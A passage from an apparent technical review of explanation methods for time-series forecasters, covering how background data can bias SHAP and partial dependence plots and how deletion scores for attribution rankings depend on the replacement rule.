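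Changing the background data can also change the attributions. The algorithm in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) selects background cases that shift the SHAP value of one sensitive input, and checks whether statistical tests would detect the biased selection. It applies only to marginal Shapley values. Someone using a forecasting model could have a similar effect by choosing the background period. For one growing series, the latest value's attribution was +13.8 against one average and −1.2 against another.

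Baniecki and colleagues attack partial dependence plots by altering the dataset used to compute them. They leave the plotted input and the model unchanged and search for values of the other inputs that move the curve towards a chosen shape. On simulated regression data and a heart disease dataset, they could reverse the direction of neural networks' rising or falling curves, and more complex networks were easier to manipulate. Such attacks rely on interactions between the plotted input and the others. For a model that forecasts latest × previous value, the slope for the latest value is the average previous value, so including more windows with high previous values turns a flat line into a rising one. The two-lag forecaster has no such interaction, so its slope stays at 0.6 whatever the data.

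None of these attacks targeted a forecaster. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) comes closest, with attacks on time series classifiers. According to the paper, earlier attacks on time series models mostly aimed to change predictions without controlling explanations.

### Deleting the highest-ranked inputs

A deletion test assumes that removing the most important inputs first should damage the forecasts quickly. Zhao and colleagues ran such a test on their nine combinations of dataset and model, with three training runs of each. They ranked the cells on 24 test windows and deleted them in that order from 24 others, 10% at a time, replacing each deleted cell by its training mean. After step $j$, the share of the model's advantage that remains is

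$$U_j=\frac{E_{\varnothing}-E_j}{E_{\varnothing}-E_{\text{full}}}$$

where $E_j$ is the mean squared error after the deletions, $E_{\text{full}}$ the error with the full input and $E_{\varnothing}$ the error with every cell replaced. The score counts early losses more heavily:

$$S=\sum_j 0.8^{\,j-1}\,(U_{j-1}-U_j)$$

Losing everything at the first step gives a score of 1, and losing the same amount at each of ten steps gives 0.45. The score can exceed 1 when a partly deleted input gives worse forecasts than a fully deleted one.

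The table compares the TempShap ranking with three others. The unsigned version of TempShap ranks cells by absolute credit, so it puts inputs that increase the error alongside those that reduce it. PAX-TS ranks cells by how strongly the forecast responds to them, and leave-one-out ranks them by the loss from deleting each cell alone.

| Data | Model | TempShap | Unsigned | PAX-TS | Leave-one-out |
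|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jena | LSTM | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Jena | Transformer | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Jena | DLinear | 1.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| ETTh1 | LSTM | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| ETTh1 | Transformer | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ETTh1 | DLinear | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Exchange rates | LSTM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Exchange rates | Transformer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
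| Exchange rates | DLinear | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

TempShap beat PAX-TS in 24 of the 27 runs and leave-one-out in 26. Two other methods of estimating cell-level Shapley values also each beat PAX-TS in 24 runs, so the advantage does not depend on TempShap's sampling method. On ETTh1, where one variable dominates, the differences were small.

Much of the advantage comes from the signs, since the unsigned ranking beat PAX-TS in only 14 runs. A model that forecasts 1.2 × latest value − 0.3 × previous value shows how. With mean replacement, the previous value receives negative credit for accuracy, so the signed ranking deletes it last. Once the latest value is deleted, the model forecasts −0.3 × previous value, which usually has the wrong sign. The error variance is then 1.57, compared with 0.13 for the full input and 1 with both values deleted. DLinear probably scores high for the same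 reason, because some inputs worsen its forecasts once their counterparts are deleted.

### When the remaining inputs fill the gaps

Zhao and colleagues then kept the same rankings, windows and deletion steps but replaced each deleted cell with an estimate from the remaining cells, assuming a joint normal distribution. TempShap now beat PAX-TS in 3 of 27 runs and beat leave-one-out in 11.

| Ranking | Median score, mean replacement | Median score, conditional replacement |
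|---|---|---|
| TempShap | 0.931 | 0.097 |
| TempShap, unsigned | 0.901 | 0.269 |
| ShapG | 0.941 | 0.054 |
| TimeSHAP, cell version | 0.929 | 0.053 |
| PAX-TS | 0.902 | 0.212 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.892 | 0.216 |

All the scores fell because neighbouring cells can supply most of the information in a deleted cell. With ten steps, even a model that lost its whole advantage at the last step would score 0.134. TempShap's median score is lower, so some deletions must have improved the forecasts in a typical run.

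The same reversal occurs in a small example. Suppose the target is the sum of a signal with variance 1 and an independent input with variance 0.2. The model receives four identical copies of the signal, averages them and adds the other input, which gives a perfect forecast. With mean replacement, the Shapley value is 0.25 for each copy and 0.20 for the other input, so deleting inputs from the highest Shapley value down removes the copies first. The leave-one-out score is 0.0625 for each copy and still 0.20 for the other input, so deleting by that score removes the other input first. The table shows the error variance after each deletion.

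| Inputs deleted | Shapley order, mean replacement | Leave-one-out order, mean replacement | Shapley order, conditional replacement | Leave-one-out order, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Score $S$ | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.495 | 0.508 |

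With mean replacement, each deleted copy weakens the signal, so deleting them together does a lot of damage. With conditional replacement, any remaining copy restores the others exactly, so the first three deletions have no effect. Recomputing the Shapley values with conditional imputation would not help, because each copy would still receive 0.25. Dividing shared credit equally, as the Shapley value does, is a different task from finding the most damaging deletion order.

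The reversal shows that a deletion score depends on both the ranking and the replacement rule. Mean replacement tests how the model reacts when inputs revert to a default value, and it favours rankings computed with the same rule. Conditional replacement tests how much of the deleted information cannot be recovered. TempShap's success under mean replacement is therefore not evidence that it identifies irreplaceable inputs. Poor conditional estimates do not explain the reversal. On ETTh1, these estimates were less accurate than the training means for 22 of 72 tested sets of deleted cells, but with ETTh1 excluded, TempShap still beat leave-one-out in only 5 of 18 runs. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to design rankings for conditional deletion.

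### Deletion scores and known answers

Experiments on classifiers provide further evidence that deletion scores depend on more than the quality of the attributions. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, compared deleting the most important time points first with deleting the least important first. A large difference between the resulting predicted probabilities should indicate a good ranking. On four standard datasets, the scores also depended on the predicted class and the replacement value. Baer and colleagues suspect that classifiers associate certain values with certain classes. If a long run of zeros resembles one class, replacing important points with zero can strengthen a prediction of that class, even if the ranking is accurate.

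A second study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), used eight datasets created so that the location of the distinguishing pattern was known. The pattern in class 1 was either stronger or longer than the one in class 0. Attributions located the pattern better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but they scored better for class 0 in six when evaluated by deletion. Correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

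The second study shows that a good deletion score does not guarantee that the attributions have found the informative time steps. Some of the deletion scores may still have been right, because a classifier may recognise a pattern from its edges alone. Attributions that mark only the edges are then faithful to the model but miss most of the planted region. The study used gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion instead of SHAP.

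Forecasting models have no classes, but their deletion scores can similarly depend on the type of window. In the two-lag example, deleting the latest value by replacing it with the mean changes the forecast by 1.2 if that value is 2, but by only 0.06 if it is 0.1. Windows far from the mean therefore dominate an average score. Reporting separate scores for periods of high, ordinary and low demand shows whether a ranking holds in all of them.
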